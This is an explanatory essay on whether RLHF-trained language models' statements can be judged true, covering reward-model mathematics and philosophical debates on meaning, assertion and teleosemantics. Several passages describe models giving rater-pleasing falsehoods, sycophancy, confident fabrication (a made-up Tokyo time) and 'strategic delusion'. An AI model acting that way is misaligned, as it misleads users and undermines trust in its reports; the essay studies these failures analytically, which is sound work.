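# Can a language model's assertions be judged against the facts when it was trained on approval?

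## Approval training and the two kinds of fact

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word or fragment of a word should come next. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of existing writing. They then adjust it, and much of that adjustment uses raters' comparisons of the model's replies to make the kind they prefer more likely. A reward computed from such judgments is called an approval signal. Yet most people who ask a chatbot about a drug dose or a tax rule want to know what the dose or the rule is, and they call the answer true or false depending on whether it gets that right. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether this practice makes sense, given how training selected the answers. Some of the disagreement comes from confusing several things that a simple example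 can separate.

### One question and two replies

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to unlock the 90% of the brain that people supposedly never use. Reply A says the figure is a myth and suggests sleep and practice as ways to think better. Reply B says people use only a tenth of their brains and suggests meditation and memory games to unlock the rest.

An object-level fact is a fact about an assertion's subject. Here the subject is the brain, and the fact is that the myth is false. Damage to almost any region of the brain impairs some ability, and scans show activity throughout it, even during sleep. The brain can also use up to 20% of the body's energy while making up about 2% of its weight, which would be strange if most of it were idle.

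A rater-level fact is a fact about what a group of raters approve, prefer or believe. In the example it is the share of raters who prefer Reply B to Reply A. That share depends on who the raters are. Macdonald, Germine and colleagues (2017), in *Dispelling the Myth*, surveyed 3,877 people in the United States about the brain and learning, including seven classic "neuromyths", one of which was the ten-percent claim. The general public endorsed 68% of the seven on average, educators 56%, and people who had taken many neuroscience courses 46%. These averages may overstate belief in the ten-percent claim, because the two most popular myths concerned learning styles and dyslexia. *Taking an educational psychology course improves neuroscience literacy* reports an earlier survey in Brazil in which 59% of participants with college degrees believed that "We use only 10% of the brain."

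Neither survey measured which reply people prefer, as a lab would. Someone who believes the myth might still choose Reply A after reading its explanation, and someone who knows the myth is false might choose Reply B because it is friendlier. But the surveys make it plausible that Reply B would win among some group of educated raters.

Reynolds (2026) argues in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that rater approval is a fact about a population and an interaction setting. Calling an approval signal "factual" or "grounded in data" therefore doesn't specify what the signal is about. For example, a lab could accurately record which answers about brains its raters prefer without learning anything about brains.

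Which facts count as object-level depends on the assertion. The sentence "Most people believe that much of the brain lies idle" is about opinion, so a good survey of the right people would settle whether it is true, though no opinion survey could settle how much of the brain people use.

### How RLHF turns preferences into training

The standard method of approval training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It begins with a model that can already follow instructions reasonably well. This model is called a policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible output y for each prompt x. The developers sample two or more replies to the same prompt and ask a rater to choose between them. Some interfaces ask for more detail. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, Lambert describes an eight-point scale, with no option for a tie, that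 Anthropic used for early versions of its model Claude. He notes that almost everyone reduces the judgment to a "chosen" and a "rejected" reply before training on it.

Raters cannot score every output that training will produce, so the developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each reply a single number r. The usual assumption, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, links these numbers to choices as follows:

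P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability moves towards 0 or 1 as the gap between the scores grows. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. Developers fit the model by minimising the average of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the recorded pairs. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) sets out this loss.

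It is worth putting the brain question through this formula. Suppose 70% of raters choose Reply B, and write d for r(B) − r(A). The average loss on this pair is then

−[0.7 ln σ(d) + 0.3 ln(1 − σ(d))]

and it is smallest when σ(d) = 0.7, which makes d equal to ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. So the reply with the false claim earns 0.85 more reward than the correction. Now replace the raters with a group in which only 30% choose Reply B. The gap becomes −0.85, and the correction earns more. The brain stayed the same throughout. No term in the loss stands for whether a reply is true, so facts about the brain can move the reward only by way of what the raters choose.

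Real reward models are less exact than this. One network scores replies to a huge variety of prompts, many of which no rater ever saw, so the reward in training is a prediction of raters' approval and can be wrong.

In the last step the developers train the policy to earn a high reward while staying near the starting model. They maximise the average value of

r(x, y) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting model, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting towards strange text that happens to score well. A larger β weakens the penalty and so means more optimisation pressure, which affects how far approved falsehoods can crowd out truths. (Arai and Tsugawa multiply the penalty by their β instead of dividing by it, so theirs runs the other way.)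 A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preferred and rejected replies directly, but the information still comes from the same comparisons.

Lambert writes that a rater's choice can reflect helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and culture and the design of the interface. The reward model compresses all of these into one number. He also observes that developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two poems is better. The brain question does have a right answer, but if developers put it through the same procedure, a vote for Reply B looks the same in the data whether the rater believed the myth or just liked the tone.

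Labs do tell their raters to reward accuracy. Lambert points to the pages of guidance that OpenAI wrote for the raters of InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, on ranking replies as helpful, truthful and harmless. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) likewise lists reinforcement learning on human evaluations of truth among the ways to make a system more truthful. Such instructions probably help a good deal, especially if raters have the time and the means to look things up. But the signal is still a rater-level one, because it records which reply the raters judged to be accurate. A rater who sincerely believes the myth will follow the instruction by choosing Reply B.

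Developers in 2026 still use human comparisons as a source of reward, but they also train models on feedback from other models and on automatic checks such as unit tests. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) and *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) both treat training on these other sources as an extension or variant of RLHF. When a model does the rating, the rater-level fact is about that model's verdicts.

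### Truth conditions

The truth conditions of a sentence are the ways the world must be for the sentence to be true. Philosophers usually state them with a schema that goes back to the logician Alfred Tarski:

"p" is true if and only if p.

Replacing p in the schema with the claim from Reply B gives: "People use only a tenth of their brains" is true if and only if people use only a tenth of their brains. The right-hand side mentions people and brains but not raters, so the claim would still be false if every rater approved of it. Evans and colleagues rely only on this schema when they speak of truth, because it is compatible with a range of more ambitious philosophical theories.

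The schema assumes that the sentence in quotation marks already means something. People rarely question this when a person is speaking, but when a neural network produces the sentence, it is an open question whether the words have their usual meaning because of something about the model or only because readers supply that meaning.

A sentence can also have meaning without being asserted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* credits the logician Gottlob Frege with separating the content of an utterance from its force, which is what the speaker does with the content. For example, the sentence "If people use only a tenth of their brains, most head injuries should do no harm" contains the myth word for word, with its ordinary truth conditions. But a neurologist who says the whole sentence does not assert the myth, and is quite likely arguing against it. So someone could grant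 that Reply B contains a false sentence and still deny that anyone or anything has asserted it.

### What can vary independently

At least three questions about Reply B are worth keeping separate:

- Does the output have truth conditions?
- What did training select for?
- Can a new fact change what the model says?

People often infer an answer to one of these questions from an answer to another, usually without enough support. Suppose a newspaper owner hires columnists purely for their popularity. Their sentences still have truth conditions, so selection for approval does not by itself remove truth conditions. It also does not make the sentences false, since popular columnists are sometimes right. By contrast, the editors of a printed encyclopedia from 1990 selected its entries for accuracy, but no discovery made since then can change a printed copy.

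If neuroscientists published a much better estimate of the brain's energy use next month, a model with fixed parameters and no search tool would go on producing the old figure, however carefully its developers had trained it for accuracy. With a search tool, the same model could find the new figure, but whether it gave that figure to a user hoping to hear about hidden mental powers might depend on what training had rewarded. Reynolds particularly stresses that showing a model's representations have content does not show that the system can detect and correct a new error.

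### Truthfulness and honesty

To say that Reply B is false is to compare a statement with the world. A different complaint would be that the model "knew better". That compares the statement with a belief, and Evans and colleagues give the two standards separate names. In slightly simplified notation, their definitions are:

- Truthful: for every S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: for every S, if the system states S, then it believes S.
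- Undeluded: for every S, if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. Honesty alone doesn't guarantee truthfulness. A model that had absorbed the ten-percent myth from its training text and repeated it would be honest but wrong. If a model instead represented the myth as false but produced Reply B because such replies earn approval, it would be neither honest nor truthful. A system could also pass all three tests by saying nothing and believing nothing, so Evans and colleagues want developers to aim for useful statements as well.

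Evans and colleagues take no strong position on what it is for an AI system to believe something. They suggest that a good way of ascribing beliefs would predict how the system behaves where it is competent, and would correspond to the computations that cause the behaviour. They prefer truthfulness as a standard partly because it is hard to establish what an arbitrary model believes. A checker can look up the facts about the brain without first working out what happens inside the network.

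They also describe how an honesty standard could backfire. If training rewards a false statement and also rewards agreement between what a system says and what it believes, the system could earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call strategic delusion. Approval training could in principle create this incentive if raters liked Reply B and the developers tested only for honesty.

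In practice, the people who apply a standard of truthfulness do not always know what is true, so Evans and colleagues propose a working standard weaker than perfect truth. It forbids "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day could feasibly have recognised as such. Reply B would be an easy case, because evidence against the myth is plentiful and public.

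### Four positions

Four views about whether a model's assertions can be judged against the facts have defenders in the recent literature:

- There is no assertion to judge. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, hold that only something that other agents can sanction is able to assert, while Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the outputs have no literal meaning in the first place, because models lack the intentions that meaning requires.
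- Approval training itself can direct a model at the truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some models, especially those with RLHF, stand in the causal and historical relations to the world that give their internal states and outputs meaning.
- Feedback settles what is correct. Arai and Tsugawa develop a consensus theory of truth for language models, which they base partly on the role of human feedback in RLHF.
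- The model tracks one target, and people judge it against another. For Reynolds, a policy can follow its raters' preferences very accurately while its assertions answer to object-level facts, and Reply B would be false for the ordinary reason that people use far more than a tenth of their brains.

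## The view that there is no assertion to judge

Anyone who calls Reply B false assumes that it makes a claim. Philosophers have attacked this assumption in different ways. Some deny that a language model's words mean anything. Others grant that the words have meaning but deny that anyone has asserted them. Others accept that models make something like assertions but object that they do so with no regard for the truth. These arguments have different consequences for someone who just wants to know whether an answer is right, so we should consider them separately.

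### Meaning and the speaker's intention

Hattangadi and Schoubye start from ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so her listeners naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said was false. If that is right, then "bat" meant the mammal when Sita said it, because that is what she intended.

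They then extend the point to words in general. A string of letters means nothing in itself, and infinitely many possible languages could give it a meaning, so a speaker has to pick out the conventions of one language. For example, "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which of the two she is speaking. The intention can be implicit, so she doesn't have to think about conventions, and even a child can have one. Roughly, the child has to say "bat" because of a thought about bats.

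They argue that models lack even implicit intentions. A model receives text as numbered chunks of characters, which often don't line up with words. Engineers can train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans, so nothing in the design marks the numbers as language. Training teaches the model to predict these chunks, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict well. Their least convincing reason is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector (a list of numbers) whether the text concerns animals or cricket. This is true only of the network's starting vector. Later layers adjust it based on the surrounding words, so the network can distinguish the two kinds of bat. Whether such information could amount to an intention remains open.

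If outputs mean nothing, how people learn so much from them needs explaining. Hattangadi and Schoubye answer that readers supply an "ersatz meaning". If an ant traced Sita's sentence in the sand, a passer-by would read it as English by pretending, in effect, that a competent speaker wrote it. Chatbot users do the same, and they choose the interpretation that is most likely to teach them something. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about a bat, they take "bat" to mean the animal rather than the piece of cricket equipment. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, likewise treats these exchanges as make-believe, in which the outputs are "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful". Mallory connects how people learn from them with how people learn from scientific instruments.

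### Reference through the history of words

Many people doubt that language models can mean anything, because a model trained only on text has never seen or touched what the text is about. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that this doesn't rule out reference, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for. They imagine ants whose tracks happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student called Luke who texts the same sentence. Luke has read one short article about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credited him with Gödel's proof. So Luke knows nothing of substance about Peano and couldn't tell him apart from Gödel. His text is still about Peano, which is why it is false, whereas the ants' tracks aren't about anyone.

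Luke, unlike the ants, belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back, through a chain of speakers and writers, to Peano himself. Mandelkern and Linzen call this the word's natural history. Experts can also help determine what a word refers to. Many people can't distinguish elms from beeches, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", the claim is false, because "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches. The words in a model's training text have natural histories just as the words in Luke's article do. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that whether a model's own words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a speech community, and they leave that open.

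Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history can't fix its reference by itself. He uses Hilary Putnam's example of a planet whose rivers contain a liquid that looks just like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. The history of the word "water" explains why it refers to H₂O on Earth and not to XYZ, because people on Earth used it around H₂O and never around XYZ. But the history can't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, since every sample of water contains oxygen, which was therefore present on all the same occasions. Ostertag argues that to explain why one thing is so rather than another, one has to cite something that makes a difference between them, and the word's history doesn't separate H₂O from oxygen.

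Deferring to chemists about the word "water" doesn't obviously help. They also call impure drinking water "water", and what they count as water in the laboratory depends on how sensitive the experiment is to isotopes. Speakers would have to defer only to the right uses, and it is hard to see how they could do that without beliefs or intentions.

The oxygen problem is a real gap in the historical account, but it affects the account of human speech too. Whatever made "water" refer to H₂O among English speakers, a model might inherit the result. Ostertag has another objection that is harder to answer. Saul Kripke, whose work inspired the historical account, thought that anyone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person who passed it on. In Kripke's example, someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark hasn't met that condition. Ostertag accepts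 that models' words could refer if models had such intentions, or if borrowing a word didn't require them, but he doubts that either is the case.

Hattangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If text in the two languages had the same statistics, a model trained on English* would plausibly end up identical to one trained on English. This suggests that a model's internal workings don't fix what its words mean. But Putnam used his Twin Earth example to make the same point about people. People on the two planets could have matching beliefs about "water" while their words referred to different liquids.

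Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject the demand for intentions outright. They separate what a sentence means from what a speaker means by it. In one example, a doctor wants Mary to have her medication at 6pm. His watch shows 4pm, so he points to Room 9, where he thinks she is, and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But his watch stopped an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse gives the medication to Jane at 7pm and can fairly claim to have followed instructions. In another example, the doctor accidentally sends the nurse a message meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", and the nurse carries out a medical test. In both cases the words had a public meaning that nobody intended to communicate.

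These cases are in tension with Sita's, in which her intention seemed to override the public reading. Hattangadi and Schoubye could reply that the nurse made a reasonable mistake about what the doctor said. But even if Sita's intention does select one of two meanings of "bat", the word must already have both meanings in English, and a sentence such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain" leaves little to choose between. Stone and Stojnić add that critics of chatbots rely on meaning all the time. Nobody could accuse a model of sycophancy, which is endorsing a user's view because it is the user's, without knowing what the model's words mean. This argument isn't conclusive, because a sceptic could rephrase every such complaint in terms of how readers tend to interpret the output, but the rephrasing is awkward and seems to gain very little.

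### Assertion and its norms

A meaningful sentence becomes an assertion only when someone asserts it. Philosophers usually treat assertion as an act with rules, but they disagree about whether the central rule is to assert only what is true, what one believes, what one has good reason to believe, or what one knows. Many also hold that a speaker who asserts something takes on commitments, such as defending the claim against reasonable challenges and withdrawing it if it turns out to be unsupported. Schlangen (2025) argued in a keynote lecture that something is a commitment only if breaking it can have consequences.

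According to Butlin and Viebahn, an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have a descriptive function and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. Outputs have a descriptive function, roughly, if they serve to represent how things are. A pre-trained model has only learned to predict text, so its outputs lack this function and it can't assert. Models that developers have fine-tuned for "groundedness" or "correctness" may produce outputs with a descriptive function, but they can't assert either, because nobody can sanction them.

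In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) explain that sanction involves other people keeping track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker being sensitive to this, and the loss of credibility being bad for the speaker. Users can certainly keep track of how often a chatbot is right. Butlin and Viebahn allow that RLHF might make some models sensitive to this, since people's assessments shape what the model does. But they see little reason to think current models have interests that losing credibility could harm. Having interests would probably require being conscious or caring about something.

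Butlin and Viebahn illustrate this with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users track its accuracy and their complaints change how it behaves, yet it seems wrong to say that they are sanctioning it or that it asserts anything about the temperature. Approval training closely resembles this case, because raters' choices work much like presses of the button. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, collecting more ratings won't by itself make a model capable of assertion. However, their argument depends heavily on what it is to have interests, which they don't fully explain. A dying man with no reputation left to lose can surely still assert that he buried the money under the shed. Presumably they would answer that he is the kind of being that people can sanction, but then they need to say more about what kind that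 is.

Williams and Bayne think that flatly denying that chatbots make assertions leaves too much unexplained. Chatbots switch between what look like different speech acts, and people worry about false statements in an answer to a factual question but not in a short story. Chatbots also give reasons for their claims and retract them under challenge, though imperfectly. But Williams and Bayne also take seriously the objections that chatbots lack understanding, beliefs, intentions, a grasp of other minds, or the right relation to norms. They propose a category of "proto-assertion", based on how the capacity to assert develops, and treat some chatbots as edge cases. Marsili has similarly suggested in a talk that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees.

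Another option is to attribute the assertion to a person who makes it through the machine. The philosopher Philip Nickel compares this to a father who makes a request through his eight-year-old daughter by sending her to buy flour. According to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, most researchers who see a gap in responsibility for chatbots' claims fill it this way, by holding the chatbot's owners responsible. Williams and Bayne are unconvinced, because in ordinary cases of speaking by proxy it is clear whose assertion it is. A company that trains a model may never have considered the question a particular user asks.

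Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues on moral grounds that models don't make assertions. Ordinarily, when one person tells another something, the speaker cares about getting it right for the listener. Almotahari calls this discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's goal in the conversation and to act accordingly. People who show such respect in a cooperative project deserve it in return. Almotahari holds that nobody owes a language model this respect and concludes that models can't have it themselves, and that without it they can't transmit knowledge in the way that assertion does. Anyone who suspects that models might have some moral standing will reject the premise that nobody owes them this respect. The argument also concerns a fairly narrow notion of assertion, and Almotahari grants that one could use the word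 for a wider range of declarative speech.

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, starts from causation instead. Drawing on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, he argues that no system can learn what causes what from correlations alone. For example, church records from Murcia in Spain between 1600 and 1836 show that rain was 71% more likely on days when people at the church had prayed for it within the past month. The researchers who studied them think that droughts led people to pray and also tended to bring on rain. But the correlation alone fits equally well with prayer causing rain. A model that learns only correlations would therefore have no grasp of causes.

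Tiehen holds that people understand beliefs and desires through their causes and effects, so such a model couldn't understand minds either. On a view that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, to assert something is to intend that a listener come to believe it, partly by recognising that intention. A system with no concept of belief can't have such an intention.

Tiehen acknowledges that other researchers dispute Pearl's claim about this kind of AI. RLHF makes the claim harder to sustain, because the model produces outputs and receives rewards that depend on them, which looks more like experimenting than passively observing. Grice's condition is also demanding, since young children seem to tell people things before they could plausibly have such complicated intentions.

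### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to chatbots in the 2024 paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They separate "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit because its designers built it to produce humanlike text, not to convey truths. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests a system that is trying to perceive the world and failing.

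In the preprint *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) mostly blames approval training. Raters tend to prefer fluent, confident replies and mark down admissions of ignorance, so models learn to answer confidently whether or not they have a basis for the answer. DeVilling calls this "structural indifference". It is a property of the reward rather than of anyone's motives, so a model can produce bullshit even if no one is bullshitting. In one example, from October 2024, a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo. It gave a time to the minute, but when the user asked whether it was sure, it apologised and admitted that it had no access to the current time.

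The Tokyo example does not show that approval training caused the behaviour. A model trained only to predict text might also have supplied a time, because that is how people usually answer the question. DeVilling also overstates when claiming that truth "carries no gradient" in the reward. Whenever most raters choose the correction over the ten-percent myth, the correction gets more reward, and training makes it more likely. So how indifferent to truth approval training makes a model depends on how well raters can tell true replies from false ones. DeVilling's remedy of rewarding justified confidence and appropriate admissions of ignorance assumes that raters can learn to recognise them.

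Williams and Bayne give a further reason for doubt. They observe that people use chatbots as they do only because the outputs are informative often enough. If being informative helps explain why a system continues to exist, its outputs may well depend on the truth even if the system cares about nothing, just as a good thermometer's reading depends on the temperature.

The charge that models produce bullshit is also in tension with the view that they assert nothing. DeVilling defines bullshit by what governs its assertoric force, that is, its being put forward as true. If models can't put anything forward as true, they can neither lie nor produce bullshit in this sense.

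### Judging a sentence, an act or a system

Suppose a librarian finds a sheet in a shared printer that reads "People use only a tenth of their brains", and nobody knows where it came from. She can look up the facts and conclude that the sentence is false. She can't yet tell whether anyone acted improperly, because the sheet might be a page from a novel or an example for a class on neuromyths. She also can't tell from one sheet how often its source is right.

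Something can deserve trust without asserting anything. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is correct when it is 20 degrees outside, but it is useless because it would also show 20 in a snowstorm. A working thermometer is reliable, although it too asserts nothing. Almotahari allows for this by suggesting that models might resemble reliable clocks, which indicate the time but are not informants about it.

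The arguments bear on truth, propriety and reliability in different ways:

| Argument | Truth of the sentence | Propriety of the act | Reliability of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs have no meaning (Hattangadi and Schoubye) | Denies that the output itself has any | Leaves nothing to assert | Leaves it open |
| Models can't assert (Butlin and Viebahn, Almotahari, Tiehen) | Leaves it alone | Denies that there is an act to judge | Mostly leaves it open |
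| Outputs are bullshit (DeVilling) | Leaves it alone | Finds the act improper | Casts doubt on it |

Only the view that a model's output has no meaning would rule out calling Reply B false, and even that view would make little difference to a user. If a program that strings letters together at random had produced the librarian's sheet, Hattangadi and Schoubye would call it meaningless, like the ant's trail. But anyone who read the sheet as English and believed it would still have a false belief about brains. A fact-checker could work exactly as before and say that each verdict applies to the ersatz meaning.

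Denying that models assert changes who can be criticized. DeVilling imagines a model that answers fifty trivia questions with 70% internal confidence and gets 35 right, exactly as that confidence indicates, but phrases every answer as "The answer is X". DeVilling faults the model because it doesn't warn users that any given answer might be wrong. If Butlin and Viebahn are right, the fault can't be an improper assertion by the model, but it might lie with developers who let a 70% guess look like a certainty.

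The charge of bullshit is also relevant to a model's reliability, but only as a prediction. The stuck needle does not respond to the temperature at all. If approval training made a model's answers equally unresponsive to the facts, any true ones would be true by luck. We can test this by measuring how often the model is right, especially on questions where raters are likely to prefer the wrong answer, without first settling whether it asserts anything.

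## The view that approval training gives the model a truth-directed function

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, first released in 2023 and published in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can give a model's internal states the function of carrying information about the world. They take no position on whether models understand language or perform linguistic acts, so someone could accept their view and still deny that models assert anything. But something can fail at its function without asserting anything, as a stuck thermometer does. If they are right, Reply B, which repeats the ten-percent myth, could similarly be a failure by a standard that comes from the model's own training.

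### Meaning without an interpreter

Coelho Mollo and Millière adapt the problem in their title from one that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary would find every string of characters defined by more characters, and looking them up would never seem to connect any of them to rice or horses. Harnad raised the problem for programs that manipulate symbols. A language model manipulates vectors instead, but if it learns only from text, it seems to have the same problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how its vectors could be about things in the world without a human reading that meaning into them.

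People use "grounding" for many things, including links from words to sensory images or to other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, is relevant here. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

### Information and function

Their solution borrows from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state represents partly by what the state is for. They take two conditions from it:

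- Information: the state must carry information about the thing it represents, as smoke carries information about fire.
- History: selection or learning must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

Carrying information isn't enough for representation, because every effect carries information about its cause, and most effects don't represent anything. Information alone also can't account for error. Some neurons in the visual cortex fire in response to edges, but they can also fire when there is no edge, as with the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing in which people see the edges of a triangle that isn't drawn. To call this a mistake, we need some fact about what the neurons are supposed to do.

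According to the most popular theory of functions, that fact is historical. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Their function is to pump, because pumping helped the owners of past hearts to survive and reproduce, and the noise didn't. Similarly, evolution selected the neurons for their connection with real edges, so they misrepresent when they fire without an edge present.

A language model meets the information condition fairly easily. The people who wrote its training text lived among the things they wrote about, so the text carries information about those things. This information is second-hand, but so is much of what people know. Most people can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it, because they learned about it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a model as another link in this chain of testimony.

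However, the same text also carries information about what people believe. It contains the ten-percent myth, debunkings of it, and evidence about who believes which. So the information condition alone can't determine whether an internal state represents how much of the brain people use or what people think about it, and the answer then depends on the state's history.

### What RLHF adds

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. The proximate function is to predict the next piece of text, and success depends only on the text. An ultimate function is something broader that the model does by predicting text, such as describing the world accurately. This function is world-involving because success at it depends on how the world is.

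They think RLHF is the clearest way for a model to acquire an ultimate function of this kind. They give a simplified example in which judges compare pairs of replies and rank them solely by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. The developers then train the model on these rankings using direct preference optimisation, the variant of RLHF without a separate reward model. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

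1. The judges prefer replies that are factually accurate.
2. Training strengthens the internal states that help the model produce the preferred replies.
3. These states help because they carry information about the relevant facts.
4. So training selects the states for carrying that information, which gives them the function of carrying it.
5. When such a state leads to a false reply, it has therefore failed to perform its function.

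In the first version of the argument, from 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière attributed the function to the model as a whole. They described learning as partly driven by how well outputs match reality, which they said endowed the model with "the ultimate function of producing factually correct statements". In their June 2025 revision, they mostly discuss the functions of internal states, add the example of the judges, and limit the claim to domains in which developers emphasised accuracy during training. But the central inference in both versions is that training selects for truth because people judge replies by their truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière repeat this inference in a blog post about the published paper.

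The revision also makes a fuller case that training on prediction alone can sometimes be enough. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT only on records of moves in the board game Othello. They found patterns in its activity that encode each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed one of these patterns to flip a piece, the network's predictions of legal moves changed to match the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière infer that these patterns have the function of tracking the board, because tracking it helped the network predict moves.

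They are more cautious about ordinary text, which has no such strict rules. Another reason for caution is that a record of legal moves always fits the state of the board, whereas people who believe the ten-percent myth regularly write text that doesn't fit the facts about the brain. A model that predicts such text well has to predict the myth where people would write it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that models can have accuracy as their function despite making many mistakes, because a function doesn't require frequent success. Prey animals flee from many harmless things because missing one predator is far worse than having many false alarms. The alarm still represents a predator, even if it is usually wrong. This seems right, so a high error rate alone wouldn't refute their view.

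### Truth as the standard for belief

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, make a parallel argument about belief. They assume for the sake of argument that models have states that represent the world, and ask whether any of these are beliefs. In their view, beliefs differ from other such states because being false is enough to make a belief defective. For example, if you aren't the head chef at a French restaurant, there is something wrong with believing that you are, even if the belief gives you more confidence in the kitchen, but you can imagine it without error.

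Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs, because the function of its internal states is to help it match the training data. A simple but false picture of the world would serve that function if it helped the model learn the data more efficiently. But human feedback can reward other things, including truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that training can then select internal states for their contribution to truthfulness. Truth becomes part of the standard of correctness for those states, so they can become beliefs.

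Their reasoning about prediction creates a problem for this conclusion. They say a false representation isn't defective if it helps the model learn the data. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't be defective if it helped the model earn reward, and a model that represented the ten-percent myth as true would earn more reward from raters who believe it. The inference from feedback to belief holds only if rewarding truthfulness differs from rewarding what raters take to be true. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument faces the same difficulty, and philosophers have discussed a version of it for decades, using frogs as the example.

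### The frog and the brain myth

A frog will flick its tongue at almost anything small, dark and moving. In a pond this usually catches a fly, but the frog will also snap at a lead pellet rolled past it. Some state of its visual system triggers the snap, and it is controversial what that state represents. If it represents food, the frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. If it represents small, dark, moving things, the frog was right about the pellet and merely unlucky that it wasn't food. The frog's evolutionary history doesn't obviously favour either answer, because the small, dark, moving things its ancestors met were usually food, so detecting either brought the same advantage.

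A chatbot's training history is similarly ambiguous. It could have given the model's internal states either of these functions:

- Truth-tracking: helping the model say what is true.
- Opinion-tracking: helping the model say what raters take to be true.

Tracking the truth and tracking the raters' opinions coincide whenever the raters are right. When the model gives Reply B, its internal states have failed if their function is to track the truth. But if their function is to track the raters' opinions, and the raters believed the myth, those states have done exactly what training selected them to do.

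Suppose training covers 1,000 factual questions, each with one true reply and one false one. On 900 of them, most raters prefer the true reply. The other 100 concern popular misconceptions, such as the brain myth, and on those most raters prefer the false reply. A model that always said what is true would give the preferred reply 900 times, while a model that always said what most raters believe would give it all 1,000 times.

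This makes the ambiguity worse for the chatbot than for the frog. Pellets were presumably rare in the ponds where frogs evolved, so there was little selection for frogs that could tell them from flies. The chatbot's training, however, includes cases where truth and opinion differ, and in all 100 of them the false reply gets the higher reward. Truth can affect the reward only through the raters' choices, as the reward model's loss showed. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* draws a similar conclusion from teleosemantics. It argues that the vectors of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning shifts what is represented towards human beliefs.

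This dependence on raters isn't decisive, because selection always works through some last step. A fly helps a frog survive only because nutrients reach the frog's cells, but nobody concludes that the frog's eyes are for detecting nutrients in its cells. Truth may similarly affect the reward through the raters' verdicts. However, false replies earned reward when raters believed them, whereas a fly that didn't nourish frogs would not have helped them survive. So if anything in approval training corresponds to food, it seems to be approval.

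The defence that a signal can be truth-directed even if it is often false doesn't help here either. A prey animal's alarm persists because there sometimes really was a predator, even though the false alarms were a disadvantage to the animal. But when raters liked a false reply, training strengthened whatever had produced it.

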